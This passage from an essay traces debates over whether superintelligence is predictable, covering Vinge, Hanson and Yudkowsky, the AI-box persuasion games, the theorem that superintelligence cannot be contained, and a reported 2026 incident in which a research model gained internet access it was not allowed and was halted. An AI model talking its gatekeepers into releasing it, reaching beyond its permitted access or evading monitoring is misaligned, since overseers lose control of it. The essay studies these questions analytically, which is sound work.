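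Bostrom's method works only if the builders get the machine they wanted. He acknowledged that a superintelligence might acquire unintended values by accident, but treated this as requiring "a serious mistake". If such mistakes are easy to make, we can learn little about the machine by studying its builders' wishes. Bostrom's point that a superintelligence need not revolt against its purpose would still hold, but the mistake would be worse because the machine would not correct it.

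The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event is partly predictable whenever we have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the American election of 1996, nobody knew for certain who would win, but Clinton was a much better bet than Dole. Nielsen also observed that proven limits apply to a superintelligence as well as to us. In 1982 physicists showed from long-established principles that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and computer scientists have shown that no computer can solve certain problems efficiently. So even without knowing how a future mind will think, people can learn some of what it will be unable to do.

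### The word that ended discussions

Sandberg's complaint was more practical. He wrote that people ended many discussions of the singularity by remarking that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, "just as Christians and other religious believers do" with the will of God, and that this left people feeling helpless. Hanson agreed that "unknowable" had become a mental block, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others to stop analysing the subject.

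The objection does not show that a superintelligence can be understood, because an idea may discourage research and still be true. But it was a fair criticism of people who used the word to avoid looking for an answer.

The remaining commentators ranged more widely:

| Commentator | Main point |
|---|---|
| Gregory Benford | Every runaway meets resistance; if a few people raced ahead, most of humanity would barely notice |
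| David Brin | The hope belongs to a long tradition of transcendence, but he thought a singularity likely and the alternatives too awful to accept |
| Damien Broderick | People should discuss the "Spike", as he called it, in public and without reverence |
| Alexander Chislenko | People always fix on the trend that is about to peak; faster hardware alone would give us very fast insects |
| Peter McCluskey | The word "singularity" encourages apocalyptic thinking and needs replacing |
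| Max More | A superintelligence would have to work with slower people and institutions, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" |
| Mitchell Porter | People should list the assumptions behind each scenario and examine every combination |

### Sullivan again, and two barriers

Sullivan contributed a revised version of his 1996 post, adding an argument based on Banks's Outside Context Problem, a threat that a society has no concepts to foresee. Sullivan took this to be what happens when isolated hunter-gatherers meet an industrial society. He thought change looks incomprehensible mainly to people who are standing still. The scientists and enthusiasts bringing about the new technology kept revising their ideas as they went, so he found it implausible that they would suddenly be unable to follow it.

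People can keep up only if the changes come slowly enough to learn from. If machines do the research a thousand times faster than people, even the best human scientists will fall behind. Sullivan accepted that such machines might "swamp us all", but he thought this neither inevitable nor especially likely.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky answered that Sullivan's claim about Turing machines was mathematically "flat wrong". He imagined a process that no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10^18) internal states could reproduce. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so it could never represent the whole process, even if the person worked through every step on paper.

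This refutes the idea that any finite mind can grasp anything a computer can do, but it less clearly applies to the thoughts of a Power. If no smaller machine can reproduce a process, the process has no shorter description, and a human can't grasp it because it contains a vast amount of detail that follows no simpler pattern. Useful ideas are usually much more compact. Yudkowsky thought it questionable that a superintelligence would use such processes, and he relied more on the argument that even a short program might have so many interacting parts that a human could read all the code without seeing what it was for. He remarked that he could simulate another person's brain by hand, neuron by neuron, and probably never notice a thought.

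Yudkowsky called this the complexity barrier, and added a "simplicity barrier". Most of what we assume about life rests on evolution, everyday physics and competition between creatures who try to outguess one another. A superintelligence that rebuilt its world from scratch might keep none of these. Anyone who wants to predict that world should therefore be able to justify each assumption to a mind that starts with none. This requirement is useful, but it also applies to Yudkowsky, who boldly predicted that evolution and competition would vanish in a future he considered incomprehensible.

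Yudkowsky thought that only the inner workings of a Power would be incomprehensible. He was inclined to bet that its observable behaviour would follow a few simple rules.

### Vinge gives ground

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated his claim in a milder form, that superhuman intelligence would yield kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said that a more level-headed view of superhumans had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. On this view, the self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a human one. The difference would lie in the unconscious machinery supplying it with ideas, so from the outside it would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

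Vinge retreated only partly, because his own intuition still favoured the strong claim. He attached an essay from 1996 that offered one "possible flavor of unknowability". In it, the merging minds of his 1993 essay behave like bacteria, which exchange genes, and like companies, which combine and split up. Losing a contest would no longer mean death, because the losers' knowledge would survive in the winners. A human reader can follow this description fairly easily, which somewhat supports Hanson, but it would not help anyone predict what a particular merged mind would do.

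Vinge also said that if engineers stopped specifying every step of their most powerful systems and turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology, he would take it as a strong clue that the singularity was coming. Developers now train large neural networks instead of writing their rules by hand, and they only partly understand the results. So machines didn't have to be superintelligent for people to come to rely on them without being able to fully explain them.

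### The argument moves to timing

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to the speed of progress. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of progress, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years. Hanson asked why, if progress depended on how fast the available minds could think, it had sped up so much over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. He also asked why ever-faster computers had made so little difference in the twentieth century. Finney suggested that computers would matter only once their combined power exceeded that of human brains.

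Hanson also examined a calculation in "Staring into the Singularity". Suppose human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and AIs running on those computers then take over the work. The AIs also need two years for each doubling, measured in their own subjective time.

1. The first doubling takes two years.
2. The AIs now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year.
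3. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on.

The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite. Hanson objected that doubling times had not shrunk as more people joined the computer industry, so there was no reason to expect them to shrink in step with increases in the researchers' speed. Yudkowsky agreed that the scenario was not plausible as it stood, and said he had meant it to illustrate feedback. Three years later, when a reader calculated that the curve should go vertical in March 2004, Yudkowsky told him it was "a metaphor, not a projection".

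On 16 September Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had decided that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans. Yudkowsky then posted an account of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which each man sees the singularity in terms of his own profession and nobody can persuade anyone else. Porter announced that he had resolved the outstanding questions by flipping a coin, and that superintelligences would be incomprehensible.

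### From trusting the Powers to designing them

Yudkowsky's view of how the Powers would behave changed more than his view of how they would think. By his own account, he was sure in 1996 that "the Powers will be ethical", and took this to mean that he would survive and become a Power himself. In September 1998 he still believed that they would be ethical, but no longer believed that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He thought that doing so might simply be more efficient, and he was prepared to accept it if it was. In his comment for Hanson's discussion, he warned readers that if he had to choose between humanity and the singularity, he would side with the singularity.

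He reasoned that moral questions have true answers and that a superintelligence would be better than we are at finding them. An AI should therefore begin without a fixed purpose and use its growing intelligence to discover what was worth doing. If nothing was, it would stop. Giving it a goal such as "serve humans" would be dangerous, because the meaning of "serve" or "humans" might change as the machine rewrote itself. In *Singularity Analysis* he reduced humanity's prospects to three questions. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each and said he did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

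| What the Powers are like | What happens to people |
|---|---|
| They need our atoms and do not value us | We die |
| They need our atoms and value us | We become Powers or stay human, whichever is more efficient |
| They value us and insist on improving us | We become Powers |
| They value us and leave the choice to us | We live in a simulated world until we choose to grow up |
| They neither need our atoms nor value us | They probably give us what we want or leave us alone |

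The argument is weak where it assumes that a machine that knows what is right will do it. Bostrom's park-bench machine could know every moral truth and go on making benches, because nothing in its purpose involves morality. Banks had made a similar leap when he supposed that any clever machine would get bored too easily to copy itself for ever.

From about 2001 Yudkowsky argued that goodness had to be designed into an AI. In *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute published that year, he looked for a way to give an AI concern for people that would survive its own improvements. Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, later illustrated the danger he had in mind with a superintelligence built to make paperclips. It would take people apart to use their atoms, without despising them. In 1998 Yudkowsky had thought that if Powers took people apart, they would have an excellent moral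 reason, but the paperclip machine would have no good reason.

This brought him close to Bostrom's position, except that Yudkowsky saw unintended values as the likely result of building a superintelligence rather than a rare blunder. It also meant giving up part of "Staring into the Singularity", because designing a machine's goals makes sense only if those goals will still guide it once it is far cleverer than its designers, which is a prediction about life after the singularity. Later researchers tried to formalize this kind of prediction.

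### The village idiot and Einstein

In 2008 Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of the supposed gap between humans and superintelligences. He suggested that most people imagine intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. His own line was longer, with a mouse first, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost touching. It continued far past Einstein.

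Yudkowsky used the picture to explain why AI might take people by surprise. A program still well below the village idiot would look hopeless to us, but it might pass Einstein soon afterwards because the two are so close together. The picture usefully corrects the habit of measuring machines by the differences between people, whose brains all have much the same design. But Yudkowsky assumed the empty stretch beyond Einstein when he drew it, and the participants in the 1998 debate had disagreed about how far along it real minds could go.

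A single scale of intelligence also fails to capture Hanson's distinction between creatures that can think abstractly and those that can't. He thought this distinction was what mattered, and denied that creatures can be ranked by intelligence so that each is baffled by those far enough above it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects what it calls the linear model altogether. It argues that an AI may be outstanding in general and still fail at tasks that look obvious to us, and that a high score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee broad ability. If that is right, there may be no particular point at which machines as a whole become impossible for us to understand, since people might easily follow an AI's mathematics but be baffled by its mistakes.

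### A test from mathematics, 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so people could test whether they understood the answers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes one example. Multiplying two large grids of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ steps with the method taught in schools. OpenAI's system found a method that takes about n^2.25. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces a trillion steps to a billion for grids with 10,000 rows. Maier reports that OpenAI published the method in October, that outside researchers have since re-proved it, and that a second AI-generated proof, released in November, shows that no method can do better.

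The other example concerns minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with a method for finding one that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying the work.

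Both cases support Hanson, because people who had not found the ideas themselves could follow them and, in the second case, improve the explanation. The November proof supports Nielsen, since it sets a limit for any superintelligence that multiplies matrices in the same model of computation.

However, understanding the answer afterwards is different from predicting it, and many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Mathematicians can be surprised safely, because a theorem does nothing while they study it and they need not accept it until they are satisfied. People facing a superintelligence with plans of its own might have to judge those plans before understanding them.

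Proofs are also unusually easy to follow, because their purpose is to let a reader check each step. The systems that produced these proofs had learned from human mathematics and wrote in its terms. A much stronger system might use concepts of its own, as Yudkowsky expected of the Powers, and there might be no translation short enough for a human. These two successes also can't show how many AI-generated results people will be able to simplify. A computer can confirm that every step of a proof is valid even if no human sees why the theorem is true. Hanson's claim will get a harder test when specialists have studied such a proof for years, with the machine's best explanations, and still cannot put the idea in their own words.

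## Stories and tests of containment, 2002 to 2026

Confinement should let people examine a machine with plans of its own for as long as they like before it can act, just as mathematicians can study an AI-generated proof before accepting it. Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement would fail. In a novel he had written a year earlier, the Blight escapes from a remote laboratory. The novel is far more vivid than the argument, so readers can easily feel that they have watched confinement fail.

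### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky called this mistake "generalization from fictional evidence". *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the term to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for writing fiction. The best-known account is Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had once come close to the fallacy when he recommended Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine* to the Extropians as a "technical study" of why nobody could control a Power.

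He wrote the essay because people kept bringing up fiction when he talked about advanced AI. More than half the time, he complained, they began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated *The Terminator* as a case from history that had happened somewhere else, asking "didn't that lead to nuclear war?" in the tone they might use about a war on Alpha Centauri. They didn't think the film was true, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date its machines start their nuclear war. But psychologists have found that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, and a film supplies a memorable example.

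An author also has to pick one outcome. Yudkowsky pointed out that characters can be ignorant, but the author can't write "I don't know". He wrote a parody of a story that is honest about its uncertainty, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 per cent. In writing about the High Lab, Vinge had to decide what the archive contained, what the scientists noticed and which ship got away.

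Each such detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Most readers who have just followed all ten would guess a higher number.

Yudkowsky made the point in terms of information. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He treated the scenario of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a claim that needs a hundred bits to reach even odds, so its odds start at about 1 in 10³⁰. After 98 bits the odds would be one to four, and another seven bits would make the claim about 97 per cent certain. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to identify the few scenarios that deserve a serious look, a step skipped by anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*.

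Plots also need the escape to happen. If the team at the High Lab had noticed something odd in the first week and switched everything off, Vinge would have had no novel. The standard rule for weighing evidence explains why this matters:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

A thriller in which a confined AI escapes is weak evidence that confinement fails in real life, because novelists would write such thrillers whether or not it does. Suppose 95 per cent of novels about confined AIs would feature an escape in a world where confinement fails, and 94 per cent in a world where it works. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01, so the thriller should hardly change a reader's opinion.

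Stories can also mislead by reassuring us. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's question about when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an ending may be much more probable than a successful defence against robot warriors, but it would not be much fun to watch. Vinge's galaxy, for example, happens to contain a weapon that can stop the Blight, and his heroes reach it in time.

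Stories also influence which questions people ask. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who started from *The Matrix* would picture armies of robots and wonder which side would win, without considering the many kinds of mind that somebody might build. A reader who starts from the Blight, which enjoys ruling lesser beings, will probably think about malice rather than about a machine that does harm as a by-product of some ordinary task.

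The essay's most candid example came from Vinge's own fiction. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, somebody remarked that Vinge didn't seem to expect much from links between brains and computers. As evidence they cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most technically advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, who does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and "was crippled". Then he realised that he was using details about a fictional character to defend a claim about real technology. He could properly have said only that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's best forecast.

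A story can therefore be modest evidence of what its author believed. But Vinge stated his belief about confinement directly in the 1993 essay, with reasons that readers can examine, so the novel adds little.

### What a story can still do

The High Lab is still useful to someone thinking about a real laboratory. Anyone who claims that a stored program could never hurt anybody because it is only data is claiming that no route leads from the data to harm. The novel describes such a route, in which the program is useful, so people build what it needs and run it. The route doesn't have to be likely to refute the claim, but it does have to be possible outside the novel. Novelists can break the laws of physics, as Vinge did with the Zones, so a story can only propose a possibility, which somebody else has to check.

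Stories can also expose assumptions people did not know they were making. The staff of the High Lab judge their machine through cameras and messages that the machine has learned to fake. Anyone designing a real laboratory can inspect their own systems to see whether their monitoring depends on any that the AI could alter, and the answer will be the same whether or not anything like the Blight could exist.

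Stories can also supply concepts, such as Banks's Outside Context Problem. People had met unforeseeable threats before 1996, but his phrase made it easier to ask whether a plan allowed for them.

A story can't establish how likely its events are. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, an essay about forecasting, Yudkowsky described one way to keep possibility separate from probability. He tried to ask whether anything ruled out each possibility, rather than "What will happen?" He recommended imagining several futures, though he warned that any specific picture can bias the person who imagines it. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky didn't always follow this method. According to the commenter, when others said that AI might not improve itself in a sudden runaway, he kept responding with arguments that it might, as if these proved that it would. Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* can make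 the same mistake by treating a possible future as the one that will happen.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky complained that television aliens have far too human minds. He predicted that real aliens would have no sense of humour. He considered this a cautious prediction, because humour is one peculiar trait among all those a mind might have. Another commenter thought this reasoning hasty, since a trait that is useful to one kind of mind may well appear in others. The same disagreement applies to the jokes of Banks's Minds.

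### The AI-box games

Before he wrote about fictional evidence, Yudkowsky had already tried to replace stories of AI escape with a test. People kept suggesting to him that developers could seal an AI inside a computer and let it communicate with its programmers only by text. He would answer that a superhuman AI would persuade them to release it, and they would reply that no words could make them do that. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI himself.

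In the game, two players typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI, and his opponent, the gatekeeper, decided whether to let it out. The gatekeeper could resolve in advance to refuse no matter what happened. Yudkowsky won if the gatekeeper released the AI, and paid a small sum if not.

The first two games had no agreed rules apart from the time limit and secrecy. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set, and said that he had kept to the restrictions on the AI player in both games:

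- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything real. Promises inside the game are allowed, but they cost nothing.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly, so tricking them into typing the right words does not count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up. They may use any reason to refuse, or none, and may drop out of character.
- The gatekeeper decides alone and cannot consult friends.
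- The AI player decides the result of any imaginary test. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that here it is and that it works.
- Neither player reveals what they said, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky played five games in all. After the first two, people began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted three of these offers once he had made sure that his opponents could afford to lose.

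| Game | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he fails | AI released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he fails | AI released |
| Third game | Gatekeeper pays a much larger sum if persuaded | AI released |
| Fourth game | As in the third | AI kept in |
| Fifth game | As in the third | AI kept in |

He stopped after the second loss, because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

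The players have never published the transcripts. Yudkowsky wanted the secrecy because he expected readers to say they would have acted differently. The worry is reasonable, but the secrecy means nobody else can check how the games went or repeat them under the same conditions. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

At least three people who had firmly decided not to release their opponent changed their minds within hours because of typed words. Three cases are still enough to refute the claim, made by many people, that this was impossible. The opponent was an ordinary human who could think no faster than they could. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner would have had much longer to prepare each message.

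We can't tell from these five games how often such persuasion would succeed. If Yudkowsky had the same chance of winning each game, his three wins are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any chance from about 15 to about 95 per cent. The gatekeepers also weren't a random sample. At first Yudkowsky would play only against people who proposed to confine a superhuman AI and couldn't imagine how it might persuade them. His later opponents seemed to him merely curious.

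The stakes may have affected the results. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper stood to gain a few dollars by refusing, but only one of the three in which giving in was expensive. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that they had set out not to care about the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real motive to win. That is plausible, but five games are too few to confirm it. Even if stakes made no difference, there would be a 3 in 10 chance that his three wins would include both low-stakes games.

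A real gatekeeper would face much higher stakes. They might believe that releasing the AI could kill everyone, which is a much stronger reason to refuse than $10. But a real AI might also have a real cure to offer, which the rules of the game forbid. Nobody knows which would influence the gatekeeper more, so a win rate from the games would not apply to a laboratory, however many games were played.

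Other people have since played the game among themselves. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* reports that the player in the AI's role seems to win about half the time. The essay calls this surprising, since the gatekeeper can always win by saying no, and suggests that the world would probably look different if people were so easy to persuade. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing who chose to play and how many games went unreported.

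The game is also narrower than Vinge's argument. Vinge's prisoner gets out by giving "helpful advice" that incidentally sets it free, so its jailers might never knowingly decide to release it. This would not count as a win under Yudkowsky's rules. If a gatekeeper accepted the blueprint for a machine that destroyed the laboratory, the AI player would still have to persuade them to open the box. So even a long run of refusals would not have shown that confinement works, because the most common failure might be one that the game excludes.

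### A theorem about every program

The games reached the research literature through *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which cites them to show that people might be manipulated by an AI that only answers questions. This is a fair use of the games, since the paper claims only that it could happen. The paper's main argument, which does not depend on human weakness, is that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can work out.

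The argument starts from the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. In outline, given such a procedure, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of the answer, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

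Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that somebody has a harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T, with its input, and ask whether T halts.
3. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where T can hurt nobody, and then carries out a harmful action.
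4. The new program gets to the harmful action only if T finishes. It is therefore harmful if T halts and harmless if T runs for ever.
5. Apply the harm checker to the new program. Its answer reveals whether T halts.
6. The same trick works for every T, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker cannot exist.

This proof is correct, but it concerns programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Containing the machine would then require a checker that the proof shows to be impossible. They support the assumption with Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". In 1996, Damien Sullivan had used the same idea to argue the opposite, that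 people could in principle follow the thoughts of a Power.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the core of the argument dates from 1953, when Henry Gordon Rice proved a similar result for every non-trivial property of what programs do. Engineers have worked with that limit ever since, because they only need to judge the program in front of them, not every possible program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

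A real guard doesn't need the perfect checker either. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. The theorem shows that no guard can do both for every program, but a cautious guard can still allow only what they can prove safe and block everything else. Such a guard will sometimes block a harmless program, but will never approve a harmful one if the proofs are sound. Time limits also help. No general method can decide whether a program will ever halt, but running it for a billion steps shows whether it halts within that limit.

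Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of the busy beaver, a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it halts. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size, but people can still find the busy beaver for particular sizes. In 2021 the case of five internal states was still open, because nobody had proved that the last 40 or so unresolved programs would run for ever. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof that the long-standing record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the winner.

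The paper already accepts that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but it argues that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER answers that an AI could surpass people at everything they routinely do without running arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. This part of the dispute is about usefulness, not computability. Vinge had raised it in 1993, when he predicted that machines under strict rules would lose out to more capable rivals. If he was right, people may fail to build a verifiable system even though no theorem rules one out.

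Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues also made their wording more careful between versions of the paper. In 2016 they wrote that "such containment" was impossible, and in 2021 they changed this to "total containment". They also accept that approximate methods might leave an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". People already accept a small risk of failure when they fly. A machine that could end civilisation would need a larger margin of safety, but how large depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the halting problem is irrelevant to that.

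The failure of the impossibility argument doesn't make any actual system safe. As CSER acknowledges, a complex program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody predicted. The theorem does rule out a universal scanner that could certify any AI submitted to it.

### The pause of September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The company had written a safety case for the training run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. A safety case concerns one system in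 one setting, so the halting problem does not rule it out, but it is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong.

OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was wrong and the second was right. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown then failed, and someone halted the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

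The most important difference between the lapse and the stories is therefore that OpenAI's staff received a true warning, halted the run and kept control of the model. They also decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training that model. At the High Lab, the machine controls what the scientists see, and they learn the truth too late to stop it. OpenAI's model was trying to answer a research question, a less dramatic aim than the Blight's.

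Noticing the lapse was enough because the model could do little harm in the time available, but it might not be enough with a much faster or more capable model. At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, two and a half hours would give the machine about 285 years. OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which would still be more than a year at the same ratio. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company also ended live internet access during the training of its frontier models. When OpenAI announced the pause, it said that it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents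 probed US government sites*. It resumed work at the start of October.

One detected lapse can't show how reliable detection is. Novels about confinement nearly always include an escape, because the plot needs one. Public reports of real lapses are biased differently, because a company can report only lapses that someone has noticed.

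## Unpredictability as a technical problem, 2008 to 2026

Monitoring can only catch a machine once it has started to misbehave. Anyone deciding whether to switch it on needs to know something about how it will behave, but John Campbell's rejection letter to Vinge implied that nobody could work out what a superhuman mind would do. Yudkowsky addressed this difficulty in two posts on Overcoming Bias, on 24 and 25 October 2008, arguing that people can often predict what a clever agent will achieve without being able to predict how. He and his colleagues later turned this idea into a set of definitions named after Vinge, and then into a problem in mathematical logic.

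### Knowing the destination but not the route

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the second of the posts, Yudkowsky imagined a friend driving him to the airport through a city he didn't know. He can't tell at each junction whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. Astronomers predict the planets' positions by calculating forward from their present ones, whereas Yudkowsky predicts the arrival without working out the route. His prediction depends on the friend wanting him to catch his flight, planning competently and knowing the roads.

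He used chess to show that such a belief can be tested. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. A weak player guessing the next move will name whatever looks best to a weak player, whichever man is moving. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change the guesses about single moves, but it does change the forecast of the final position, which should be one of the enormous number in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss would count against the belief.

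Some readers thought that none of this required intelligence. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path through the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. When LessWrong reposted the essay in 2012, as *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a reader made the same objection with a coin. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but a long run of tosses will come out close to half heads. Another reader had already given a good answer, which was that you can work out where the ball will finish if you know the odds of every bounce, but you can't work out who will win from the odds of each of Kasparov's moves unless you also know that he is trying to win.

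A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. This comparison explains most of what seems mysterious in Yudkowsky's examples. An outcome is predictable when something keeps choosing its actions for their effect on that outcome and is strong enough to overcome whatever gets in the way. The forecast fails when it isn't strong enough, as when somebody leaves the windows open in a blizzard and a small boiler can't keep the room at 20°C.

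### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In the earlier post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky compared Kasparov with an imaginary player that picks its moves at random, giving each move the probability Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov playing it. The example later appeared on Arbital with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match.

Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White always does at the start of a game. A forecaster who knows the rules but has no idea which moves are good gives each move a probability of 5 per cent. This forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that things they call 5 per cent likely happen 5 per cent of the time, because Deep Blue has to play one of the 20 moves and so exactly one in 20 of the forecasts comes true. This kind of calibration is easy to achieve. A reader of the 2008 post observed that somebody who knows a coin lands heads 99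 times in 100 could still say "50 per cent" for each side and be perfectly calibrated.

RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities the forecaster assigns to Deep Blue's moves, so the forecaster has the same expectations for both players on any single turn but expects opposite results over a whole game. Suppose, generously, that half the legal moves in every position are good enough to keep a player in the game. RandomBlue then has an even chance of surviving each turn, and a (½)⁴⁰ chance, or about one in a trillion, of surviving 40 turns. Deep Blue finds a playable move nearly every time. The forecaster can therefore be almost certain that Deep Blue will beat an amateur and that RandomBlue will lose to one, even without giving any move more than a 5 per cent chance.

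A forecaster with unlimited computing power would not give Deep Blue's moves equal odds, because they could follow every line of play to its end and know which moves were strong. Real forecasters know that Deep Blue will play a strong move but don't know which moves are strong. Together, these two facts let them forecast the result.

The difference is clearest when a player does something odd. Suppose the player can give up its queen for no visible gain. The forecaster believes that one such sacrifice in a hundred is sound and the rest are blunders. For simplicity, suppose also that Deep Blue makes every sound sacrifice and no unsound ones.

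| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's chance that it gives up the queen | 1% | 1% |
| When it does so | Only if the sacrifice is sound | Whenever the draw lands on that move |
| Chance that the sacrifice is sound, once it has happened | 100% | 1% |

Deep Blue and RandomBlue were equally unlikely to make the move. If Deep Blue makes it, the opponent should expect to lose sooner than before, because the machine has found something the opponent missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes it, the opponent has probably just won a queen.

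This reasoning relies on the machine working properly. If a bug made Deep Blue play a random legal move once in every 200 turns, and it had 20 moves to choose from, the bug would produce this particular sacrifice about once in 4,000 turns. If one such sacrifice in a hundred is sound, the forecaster can still be about 98 per cent sure that Deep Blue has found a sound one. But if only one in 10,000 is sound, the bug is the more likely explanation, by odds of about five to two. The stranger the move, the more the forecaster should suspect a fault. People who watch an AI do something bizarre often face this choice without knowing the bug rate.

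Yudkowsky wrote that his random player, RandomBlue, would sometimes open with a dreadful pawn move that the real Kasparov would never make. A reader replied that if Yudkowsky was sure of that, his forecast would give the move a probability of zero, and RandomBlue would never make it either. The objection is correct for any move the forecaster can confidently rule out. RandomBlue loses because of the bad moves that its forecaster can't tell from good ones. Another reader noticed that RandomBlue is therefore one of a range of possible random players, whose strength depends on the forecaster. If Kasparov supplied the odds for his own moves, the random player would be formidable, and with a perfect forecaster it would play exactly like Kasparov.

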